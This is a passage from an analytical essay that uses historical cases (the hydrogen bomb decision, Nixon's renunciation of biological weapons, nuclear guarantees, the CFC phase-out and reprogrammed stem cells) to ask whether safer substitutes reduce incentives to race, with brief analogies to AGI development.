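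The argument became public in November, when Senator Edwin Johnson revealed on television that American scientists were trying to make a superbomb (Air Force Magazine, 2015). On 31 January 1950, Truman (1950) directed the Commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Department of Defense. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he cited his responsibility to make sure the country could defend itself, and said work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

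Formally, Truman's order was only to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. In a passage of their recommendation quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, his own advisers worried about whether a feasibility programme would prejudge more fundamental decisions. The scientists had already explained that the only conclusive way to learn whether the bomb worked was to build one, so the programme probably would.

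### Mike and King

In November 1952 the United States tested both the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, and the most powerful version of its substitute, the fission bomb. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the country's two nuclear weapons laboratories, compares the two in his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

| | Ivy Mike | Ivy King |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Thermonuclear | Fission only |
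| Energy released | 10 megatons | 500 kilotons |
| Purpose | To show that a small fission explosion could ignite a very large fusion explosion | To provide a very powerful bomb by extending existing technology |

The National Security Archive notes that Mike destroyed the Pacific island of Elugelab. But Mike used liquid deuterium as fuel and was far too heavy for any aircraft, so it was a proof of principle rather than a weapon. The physicist Hans Bethe had proposed King as a substitute for the Super programme, but by 1952 King had become the backup.

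Mike released 20 times as much energy as King, but by the two-thirds rule it would have destroyed only about seven times the area. McMahon's figures imply that an ordinary bomb of 1949 would have destroyed about 6.5 square miles. If that bomb released between 20 and 50 kilotons, King would have destroyed roughly 30 to 55 square miles, and three or four bombs of that size would have covered Moscow. One Mike would have covered the city, but much of the damage would have fallen outside it.

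King was therefore a very good substitute against the targets that existed, but it left little room for improvement. A larger fission bomb needs more scarce uranium or plutonium, while a thermonuclear bomb can be made larger by adding cheap fuel. The committee had compared a mature fission technology with the first, clumsy version of the Super, and expected smaller Supers to have no chance of competing economically with fission bombs. This was wrong, and thermonuclear designs spread to weapons of many sizes.

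### York's case for waiting

York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored his example. In reality, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 400 kilotons in August 1953, partly powered by fusion but limited in size. The United States tested a more practical thermonuclear design, Bravo, in March 1954. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb comparable in principle to Mike in November 1955.

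York argues that if the United States had waited, it would still have had King by November 1952, or earlier, because preparations for Mike had set the date of both tests. The Soviet test of 1953 would only have matched King. American scientists would have detected fusion in the debris and started a crash programme, which would have produced a device like Mike in April 1956 if it had moved at the pace of the actual programme. York thought it might have moved faster, because by 1953 the country would have had better computers, more theory and results from the booster tests. He therefore estimated a date between September 1955 and April 1956.

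In York's "worst plausible" world, the Soviet superbomb still arrives in November 1955, at about the same time as the American one. In the world he considered most probable, it arrives in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists have no American explosion from which to learn that a better design exists. A lead of a few months would hardly have mattered either way, since a country typically needs several years to turn a successful prototype into a large arsenal, and the United States had more production capacity.

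The weakest part of this timetable is its assumption about how quickly the United States would have caught up. The design that Edward Teller had promoted for years did not work, because heat alone could not ignite the fuel without strong compression. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the solution in 1951, during the final calculations for a fusion experiment that the United States had added to its programme in response to the first Soviet test. York assumes that a team starting in 1953 would have had a similar insight about as quickly. It might have taken two years longer, which would have left the Soviet Union as the only country with a superbomb for some time. York argues that the fission stockpile, along with King, would have protected the United States even then. His case therefore depends less on dates than on how well fission weapons could have substituted for a superbomb while the United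 States was behind.

York also thought that without an American crash programme, the discovery might have come late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, to agree to forgo the weapon. He put the odds of this at much less than even, but thought the benefit would have justified some risk.

### The reply from Soviet history

Soviet scientists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb well before Truman's decision. Yakov Zel'dovich led a group studying the problem from 1946. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* says that Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, joined the effort in June 1948. At that point the Soviet Union did not yet have a fission bomb.

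In his memoirs, Sakharov wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. He believed Stalin and his circle would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and continued either way. Sakharov was a junior scientist in 1950, so this is his later judgement of the leaders he worked for rather than a record of what they said. It is still strong evidence against the idea that American restraint would have led the Soviet Union to hold back. It weakens York's main argument much less, because that argument already assumes the Soviet Union would have gone ahead.

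But American decisions did affect the pace. The Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, reports that a high-level Soviet committee discussed how to advance the work no more than four days after Truman's directive. Within a month, the government had ordered a one-megaton bomb for 1954.

The Soviet Union had its own version of King. In 1950 its designers calculated that they could quickly build a fission bomb 50 to 100 times as powerful as their first, and they considered it fully competitive with the thermonuclear design they were developing. But their scientific council concluded that it could not replace that design, because the hydrogen bomb would open the way to virtually unlimited energy. They finished developing the big fission bomb in 1953 and never tested it. Both countries thus chose the technology with more potential over a substitute that could have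 met much of their immediate need.

How much the Soviet Union learned from American tests is still in dispute. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, suggested that fallout from Mike could have given away its design. Goncharov's account points instead to a later test, Bravo. After Mike, the Soviet security chief, Lavrenti Beria, ordered more effort on the existing Soviet design, which could never have matched Mike. Soviet scientists did not discover how to use radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel until March and April 1954, after Bravo. Their other ideas had already failed, and Bravo convinced them that an effective method existed.

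This supports York's view that an American delay would have slowed the Soviet Union. The slowdown might have been smaller than he thought, because Soviet scientists had started looking for a two-stage design before Mike and had given up on one of the main alternatives before Bravo.

### The three questions

Fission bombs were a good substitute for the hydrogen bomb for destroying Soviet cities, but the government had wider aims. In 1950 the National Security Council judged that American atomic weapons could deliver a serious blow, but doubted that this would make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army out of Western Europe. Larger bombs would not obviously have solved either problem. Many of the people advising on the choice could not have judged this, because secrecy kept the basic facts from them. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, George Kennan, a senior State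 Department planner whom the committee consulted, never knew how many fission bombs the country had.

It is harder to judge how well fission bombs would have countered a Soviet Super, since the United States never had to rely on them for this. One of McMahon's arguments does not depend on matching the damage done by each bomb. He argued that an attacker could use a few Supers on cities and save its fission bombs for American air bases, leaving little to retaliate with. But American Supers on those bases would have been just as vulnerable, so the danger he described was a reason to protect and disperse the bombers, whatever they carried. The committee and York seem to have the better case on this question, although Truman had to decide without knowing, as York later did, how slowly the Soviet programme would advance.

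Neither country could see whether the other was holding back from research, but each could expect to notice a large test. McMahon thought a test would be of little use as a warning if the Soviet Union was far ahead by then. York thought the warning would have come early enough, because a country still needs years after its first test to build an arsenal. If he was right, the United States could have waited safely without knowing what Soviet laboratories were doing. But an AI developer that waits for proof of a rival's success may have little time to catch up, because the rival can run thousands of copies of a more capable model almost immediately after training it.

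## Biological weapons and nuclear guarantees: when states accepted a substitute

Two decades after deciding to pursue the hydrogen bomb, the United States gave up biological weapons without any promise that the Soviet Union would do the same. Several American allies that could have built nuclear weapons have also gone without them, relying on an American promise of protection. In both cases, American nuclear weapons were the substitute, and the rival kept the kind of weapon that the United States or its allies had forgone.

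### What Nixon gave up

Biological weapons use living organisms, such as bacteria and viruses, to infect people, animals or crops. The United States had worked on them since the Second World War. By the late 1960s, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the Army had stockpiled the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, as well as two toxins and three organisms meant to incapacitate people rather than kill them.

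The United States had only a small force for delivering biological weapons. The main study behind the decision, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), listed eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles in service for biological agents. The whole programme cost $36.4 million a year.

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons, said the United States would dispose of its stocks, and limited research to defence. He extended the renunciation to toxins three months later. He kept chemical weapons. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the chemical programme was meant to deter chemical attacks and allow retaliation if deterrence failed.

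### How much the nuclear deterrent counted

In October 1969, National Security Council staff summarised the case for and against each type of weapon and found that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Nobody could reliably predict or confine their effects. Retaliation would be slow, because the country would have to detect the attack, deliver its own and then wait for people to fall ill. In an all-out war, biological weapons would also probably be redundant alongside nuclear ones. Only this last point concerns a substitute, since slow and unpredictable weapons would have been a poor investment even for a country without nuclear bombs.

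Nuclear weapons came up more when officials met to discuss the options. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) contains the minutes of a 30 October discussion led by Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. He summarised the case against lethal biological weapons as being that they were ineffective for retaliation and that nuclear and other weapons were available. Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, could imagine the United States using biological weapons first in some circumstances, but thought it would then use nuclear weapons as well. Kissinger asked why it would need both.

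Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that it would depend on how much destruction was wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe.

The officials also considered whether nuclear weapons could substitute for chemical weapons. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed the argument that nuclear and other weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack. It added that the nuclear threat might be more credible if the United States had no chemical weapons to use instead.

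| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | After an incubation period | Mostly rapid |
| Use on a battlefield | Limited | Wide |
| Knowledge of the Soviet programme | Thin | Extensive, with important gaps |
| Annual American spending | $36.4 million | $172 million proposed, including tear gas, herbicides and protective equipment |
| Nixon's decision | Give up the weapons, keep defensive research | Keep a stock for deterrence and retaliation |

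Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical weapons, which generals could see a use for. If having nuclear weapons had been a sufficient reason, he could have given up both. The United States had also had nuclear weapons for nearly the whole life of its biological programme, and had kept building up the programme anyway. The nuclear deterrent made it safer to give up biological weapons, but their low military value seems to have been a stronger incentive to do so.

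Public protest helps explain the timing. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) shows that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird requested the review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism. Accidents with chemical agents and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn attention to the subject. Nixon also expected political credit, and had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved such a result. But much of the anger concerned chemical weapons, so protest cannot explain why Nixon gave up only biological ones.

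It is harder to tell how much the fear of proliferation mattered. Everyone at Kissinger's meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and the main study noted that even a limited industrial base would be enough to make crude ones. A nuclear power has an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that lets much poorer countries threaten its cities. Yet the study's list of reasons against keeping lethal agents did not include the danger that other countries would copy the United States. The closest reason it gave was that keeping them would limit American flexibility in arms control.

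### Deciding without knowing what the Soviet Union would do

American officials knew little about the Soviet biological programme. The intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had the means to develop biological weapons, but the National Security Council staff called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". Britain had proposed a treaty banning the weapons, with a procedure for investigating complaints but no routine on-site inspections. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group warned that the United States could not detect violations on its own.

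The group also gave a reason to sign anyway. If the United States was going to limit itself to research regardless, the treaty would leave it no more exposed than it already was and might inhibit other countries. This matches the version of the worked example in which each player does best by holding back, no matter what the other does. Assurance about the Soviet Union would have been welcome, but the decision did not depend on it.

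The Pentagon had argued, according to Time's *Defense*, that the country needed these weapons to match the Soviet ability to wage chemical and biological war. Vannoy told Kissinger more specifically that if a strict agreement limited nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. In that case, nuclear weapons could lose their value as a substitute for biological ones. Later agreements did limit nuclear weapons, but both countries kept thousands of them.

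Biological agents were badly suited to a role between conventional and nuclear weapons, even though a president might hesitate to answer a limited attack with a nuclear one. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, defends the old chemical and biological arsenal as a buffer of this kind. Vannoy's best example was an agent that would weaken the defenders of an island before a landing. It would take two to four days to cause a fever, which would last a week to ten days, and he acknowledged that it might kill some children, elderly people and people who were already ill. A White House science adviser at the meeting said there was little data on how well the agent would work even in that case.

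The United States also kept the ability to resume production. Officials estimated that producing biological weapons from scratch would take two to three years, but the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* noted that research and the existing plant would allow a much quicker return. The United States later gave up part of this ability by destroying the stocks and converting the plant. Defensive research preserved some of the knowledge, but it also blurred the line between defensive and offensive work, since the Joint Chiefs maintained that testing a defence required making something to test it against.

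### The convention and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention created no inspectorate, but countries that suspect a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

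The Soviet Union joined the convention and expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly developed biological weapons alongside the military's laboratories. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992, said it had employed some 30,000 people at its height. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme more carefully.

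Wampler describes several sources of this suspicion. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme said publicly that spraying bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. American defensive research left room for studying offensive uses. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. This came too late to explain the founding of Biopreparat, but it would have given Soviet officials a reason to carry on.

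In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western experts argued about the cause for more than a decade, until Russia allowed a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to investigate. In 1969 Meselson had given Kissinger studies of the risks and limited usefulness of biological weapons. His team found that on a single day in early April, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line.

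President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and Russia admitted that the offensive programme had continued in breach of the convention. Negotiators later drafted a protocol to add monitoring. The United States rejected it in 2001, citing doubts that the monitoring could catch violators and risks to defensive research and commercial secrets.

### Why the United States did not resume its programme

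Ignorance partly explains why the United States did not resume making biological weapons. For most of the 1970s, it had no firm evidence of what Biopreparat was doing. But American officials accused the Soviet Union of a violation soon after Sverdlovsk, and in 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme. The United States still did not resume production.

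A Soviet lead in biological weapons did little to reduce the value of the American substitute, the threat of nuclear retaliation. The United States could make that threat against an open biological attack whether or not it had biological weapons of its own. After a secret attack, it might not know whom to punish, and biological weapons would then have been as useless as nuclear ones. The National Security Council staff had concluded in 1969 that little beyond public health measures, and perhaps better warning devices, would help against a secret attack. So although the Soviet programme was dangerous, matching it would not have made Americans much safer.

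With chemical weapons, the United States faced the same rival and had the same nuclear deterrent, but President Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to restart production, as Mauroni notes. Part of the difference may be legal, since the 1972 convention did not cover chemical weapons. The military case for them was also stronger, because a force under chemical attack has to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing, and a response in kind would impose the same burden on the attacker. Nuclear bombs were therefore a less complete substitute for chemical weapons than for biological ones when a rival was ahead.

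The Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal, but it expanded its biological weapons programme anyway. A good substitute made restraint possible for the United States, but it was not enough to make the Soviet Union hold back. Secrecy protected the Soviet programme from outside pressure, and the people who ran it justified it by their distrust of the Americans.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons supports a narrow form of the argument that alternatives to AGI weaken the incentive to race. He could tolerate Soviet cheating because he kept nuclear weapons, which were more powerful than the weapons he gave up. Advocates of tool AI usually propose to keep the less powerful technology. Their tools would need to protect a country from a rival's AGI about as well as nuclear weapons protected the United States from Soviet biological weapons. Drexler hoped AI services would do roughly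 that.

### Relying on another country's bomb

A nuclear guarantee is a promise by a nuclear-armed state to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The ally gets some of the protection of a bomb without paying for one, but the guarantor decides whether to use it. During the Cold War, West Germany and South Korea each faced a rival that had the bomb or was protected by a state that did. Most of the guarantee's value to them was therefore in protecting a country that was already behind, and this depended on whether an American president would really risk American cities for an ally.

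Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber tested the effect of such promises in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). They combined a case study of South Korea with a statistical analysis of whether states since 1945 explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. Their hazard models estimate the chance that a state which has not yet taken one of these steps will take it in a given year. For example, if 2% of unprotected states began exploring a bomb each year, a hazard ratio of one half would mean that 1% of protected states did.

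Research has found that states with a nuclear guarantee were significantly less likely to move towards nuclear weapons. This fits the idea that a good enough substitute reduces demand for the technology it replaces. But only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so any estimate of how guarantees affect that final step rests on very few cases.

States also do not receive guarantees at random, which can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a guarantee halves the chance that a state seeks a bomb, and guarantees go to states in dangerous regions, where the chance would otherwise be 20%. Their chance falls to 10%. If states in safer regions have a 10% chance without a guarantee, a simple comparison would show no effect, even though the guarantees had prevented half the attempts in the dangerous regions.

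Guarantees that have no effect could still appear to work if the United States offered them only to states that had already accepted its wishes on nuclear weapons. If those states had a 5% chance of seeking a bomb and others had a 20% chance, the guarantee would appear to cut the risk by three quarters. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a country's wealth or its military disputes, but a government's private willingness to give up the bomb is much harder to measure.

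South Korea is a useful case because its American security guarantee weakened while the threat from North Korea remained. In 1971 Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions stationed there. President Park Chung-hee then began a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, which suggests that the guarantee had been holding him back. A renewed promise was not enough to stop him. He abandoned the purchase in 1976, after the United States had also called its wider security relationship with South Korea into question.

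### The threat behind the guarantee

Gene Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that threats were decisive in West Germany too. Gerzhoy finds that West German leaders persistently doubted the American guarantee and wanted an independent deterrent, and that they gave up this aim because the United States threatened to abandon them militarily if they did not. This contradicts the usual account, in which they felt safe under American protection and had no need for a bomb.

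He thinks such threats work only when the ally depends on its protector for defence and believes that the protection will continue if it complies. West Germany depended heavily on American troops. If its leaders had expected the troops to leave anyway, the threat would have given them another reason to build a bomb.

In the worked example, a player whose substitute is worth 10 when it is behind will build if building brings 15. An ally that builds may face a further penalty, losing its protector's troops while its own bomb is still years away. If that penalty exceeds 5, the ally does better by holding back, even though the guarantee is no more reassuring than before. On Gerzhoy's account, West Germany is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a substitute reduces the incentive to build, and stronger evidence that penalties do.

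Selection bias is a smaller problem here than in a comparison across countries, because Gerzhoy follows the decisions of one government that did want the bomb. But this is a single case, and West Germany was unusually dependent. The effects of the guarantee and the threat are also hard to separate, since a threat to withdraw protection only works on a government that values that protection.

### Britain and France

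Britain and France built bombs despite being close allies of the United States. Britain decided to build one in January 1947. The United States had cut off most nuclear cooperation with other countries in 1946, and British ministers also wanted the status and independence that a bomb would bring. The North Atlantic Treaty promised Britain American protection two years after the decision, but this did not persuade Britain to reverse it, and Britain tested its first bomb in 1952.

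France is a better test, because it made most of its important decisions as a member of the alliance. In 1956 the United States forced Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt during the Suez crisis, which showed the French how far their interests could differ from America's. France tested a bomb in 1960. The following year, President Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would be ready to trade New York for Paris.

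Neither country lost American protection by building a bomb, and from 1958 the United States helped Britain with its weapons. The penalty that Gerzhoy describes in West Germany was therefore weak or absent for them. Both countries also wanted the prestige of a nuclear power and control over their own defence, which an American guarantee could not give them.

### Who can see whom

Among allies, whether rivals could see each other holding back mattered less than whether the protector could see what its ally was doing. West Germany already knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, so it had no Soviet restraint to look for. But the United States had to be able to detect disobedience by its allies for its threats to punish them to work. It had good sources in allied countries, and South Korea's attempt to buy a large French plant was hard to hide.

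The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty added inspections of civilian nuclear sites in states without nuclear weapons. These inspections help allies such as South Korea and Japan reassure each other. Biological weapons have no equivalent system, and a laboratory can look much the same whether it is developing a vaccine or a weapon. American restraint on biological weapons nevertheless lasted without inspections. States that rely on a nuclear guarantee instead of their own weapons can tolerate less uncertainty, because the guarantee can lose its value after an election in the country that provides it.

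South Koreans have voiced this concern openly. In a survey published by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in 2022, 71% of respondents wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build them if the North Korean threat grew. That April the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As in earlier cases, an ally's interest in a bomb led its protector to improve the security guarantee it offered as a substitute.

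European governments have looked for a second nuclear guarantee. In March 2025, amid doubts about American commitment under Donald Trump, President Emmanuel Macron proposed a debate on using France's nuclear deterrent to protect other European countries. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, welcomed the discussion and said Poland should also consider options related to nuclear weapons. A French guarantee would make Poland less dependent on the United States, but France has far fewer warheads, and its president would still have to risk a nuclear attack on French cities to defend an ally.

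## CFCs and embryonic stem cells: when a safer substitute appeared

Governments made the decisions about hydrogen bombs, anthrax and nuclear guarantees. For ordinary products, companies and customers also decide, and they may see no reason to pay more for a safer version. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Substitutes replaced them almost completely under a binding treaty. Scientists also developed a substitute for embryonic stem cells, which they obtain by destroying human embryos, but no treaty required anyone to switch, and many laboratories used both.

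### How DuPont shelved its substitutes

Chemists at General Motors discovered CFCs in the 1920s. The chemicals were cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them for cooling, spraying, cleaning electronics and blowing foam. By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont owned nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's response over the next two decades. The company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and argued that regulators could safely wait two or three years for the results.

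Companies that sold spray cans moved faster. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other large firms followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The spray-can companies could switch to propellants without chlorine, and worried customers gave them a reason to. The United States ended the use of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. World production dipped, but it was rising again by the early 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. European governments had rejected a similar ban, so their companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the U.S. ban.

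CFCs in refrigerators were harder to replace. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The pressure to find a better one then eased, as the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4% and the new Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation. DuPont stopped funding the search. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". The environmental group Greenpeace says in *Du Pont* that the company suspended the research because it knew Reagan would not press for action. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since an expensive refrigerant could only sell if a law removed the cheap one, and in the early 1980s no such law was coming.

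### Whether regulation or substitutes came first

In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year, two DuPont scientists calculated that the growing use of CFCs would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. One of them, Joe Steed, and Kevin Fay, the director of the industry's lobby group on CFCs, both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits, and it resumed work on substitutes.

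Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit was a major reason for this. Competition had kept the real price of CFCs flat for more than a decade, so DuPont had little profit to lose by replacing them, and Arrow's replacement effect was weak. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few companies had the skill and capital to make them. But the substitutes would have been nearly worthless to DuPont as long as a competitor could still sell CFCs.

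A rule that applied to every manufacturer solved that problem at a modest cost to customers. If the refrigerant made up 1% of a refrigerator's price, paying five times as much for it would add only 4% to the price. A manufacturer had little reason to accept even that increase while its competitors did not, but under a common rule they could all pass it on to customers.

DuPont's European rivals suspected that it had changed its mind because it had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted to force them out of a market they still dominated abroad. They reluctantly accepted limits on world production, but only ones that allowed some growth. DuPont, in turn, would support a treaty only if it was assured that the Europeans would gain no advantage from it.

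The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required industrialised countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely, but it gave no timetable. Company officials told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

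DuPont executives said only the science had persuaded them. Maxwell and Briscoe think management had effectively decided in 1986, and they report that one vice-president wanted DuPont to announce first so that a competitor would not get the credit. Both accounts are probably partly right. In 1987 the company still said the evidence justified a limit on CFCs but no immediate cut, so the panel's findings seem to have determined when it acted. The prospect of better margins had made the decision much easier.

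The treaty and DuPont's announcement prompted a lot of research. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes how Petroferm, a small Florida company, put a chemist from the petroleum business to work on a new solvent. DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents for new refrigerants by the end of 1989, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*, and the company introduced its first products in 1991. Without waiting for DuPont, electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

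The basic chemistry of the substitutes was known before the rules were made, but most commercial products came later. DuPont's early compounds had no effect on the market while they remained in its laboratories, but they did affect the negotiations, because once industry conceded in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years, regulators could ask for much deeper cuts. Spray cans already had a cheap replacement, and American companies began to switch without a law requiring it. European companies could have used the same propellants but mostly didn't, which suggests that even a good, affordable substitute may not be enough when customers aren't asking for it.

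### How the treaty changed each country's best choice

Countries still have to choose to join a treaty. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma among many countries, each tempted to leave pollution cuts to the others. He proves that in this setting, an agreement with no outside enforcer can sustain full cooperation only among a "small" number of countries. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can be few enough.

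In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett (2005) counts the Montreal Protocol among the few environmental treaties that succeeded, and argues that treaties have to restructure incentives so that cooperating is in countries' interest. The protocol did this partly by restricting trade. Its members commit to restricting trade with non-members in the substances it covers, as Shepherd (2014) notes in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*. One purpose was to stop "leakage", in which production moves to countries outside the treaty, but the restrictions also made staying outside costly.

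A simplified version of Barrett's model shows how. Suppose there are 101 countries, and that cutting CFCs costs each of them 20 more than it gains from its own cut. Without trade restrictions, every country is better off by 20 if it stays out, however many others join. Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading with each other, and that each lost trading partner costs a country 1. A country that joins loses its trade with the non-members, and one that stays out loses its trade with the members:

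| Other countries that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 + 100 = 120 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 + 60 = 80 | 40 |
| 60 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 80 |

Once more than 60 of the other 100 countries have joined, joining is the better choice, and each new member increases the advantage of joining for the rest. In general, with *N* countries, a net cost of joining *c* and a loss *g* for each trading partner lost, the tipping point is (*N* − 1)/2 + *c*/(2*g*) other members, which is always more than half of the other countries.

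The trade restrictions therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with two stable outcomes, one where nobody joins and one where everybody does, so countries need assurance that others will join. The protocol provided some assurance by taking effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The threat to restrict trade was also believable, because members lost little by refusing to trade in chemicals they were giving up anyway.

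Other incentives were present at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the trade restrictions contributed. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that the market for refrigerants shrank for countries outside the treaty, but also that rich members helped pay poorer members' costs and shared technology with them. India, which had planned to expand its use of CFCs, at first resisted joining. Poorer countries objected that the industrialised world consumed more than 80% of all CFCs, and in 1990 they won a fund to help them switch. The United States had acted on aerosols without a treaty, so for some countries the net cost of joining may have been small or even negative.

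Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol. By 2018 it had halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The first generation of substitutes still damaged the ozone layer, though much less, and many of the later ones are powerful greenhouse gases.

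### Cheating that showed up in the air

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, once a common ingredient in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Scientists later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

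Even after decades of progress on substitutes, some manufacturers preferred the banned CFC-11 when they thought they could get away with using it. They were caught because the chemical has no natural source and stays in the air for decades, so a few monitoring stations can detect production that no government has declared. The results still took about six years to come out. Countries that kept to the ban lost very little in the meantime, because cheaper foam in a Chinese factory did not threaten their security.

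### Ian Wilmut gives up cloning

Embryonic stem cells are valuable because they can develop into any tissue in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first extracted them from a human embryo in 1998. Scientists hoped to use cloning to make stem cells that matched a particular patient. They would put the nucleus of one of the patient's cells into a human egg, grow an embryo and take stem cells from it. This would require a supply of human eggs and destroy embryos.

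In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University published a way around both. The researchers inserted four genes into ordinary mouse cells, which reverted to a state much like that of embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 his group and Thomson's each reported doing the same with human cells. Biologists call these cells induced pluripotent stem cells, or reprogrammed cells for short. The early ones were not ready for patients because one of the four genes promotes cancer. Scientific American's *Potent Alternative* reports that six of 37 mice made with that gene died of cancer within 100 days, while none of 26 made without it did.

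Days before the human results came out, Dawn's *British expert drops cloning with embryos* (2007) reported that Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, was turning to Yamanaka's method. Wilmut had won a licence to clone human embryos two years earlier but decided not to pursue it. He told reporters that cloning had become obsolete, and his reasons were more scientific than ethical.

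Wilmut's choice was easier than it may sound, because neither he nor his colleagues had managed to get stem cells by cloning an adult human cell. Other scientists seem to have reached the same conclusion. *Comparative analysis of regulations and studies on stem cell therapies* reports that a June 2024 search of two large clinical trial registries found one result for cloning, 164 for reprogrammed cells and 73 for embryonic ones.

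Embryonic stem cells worked, and their users were in less of a hurry to replace them. Thomson himself said at the time that giving them up was premature, because reprogrammed cells might differ from them in ways that mattered to patients.

### What the laboratories did

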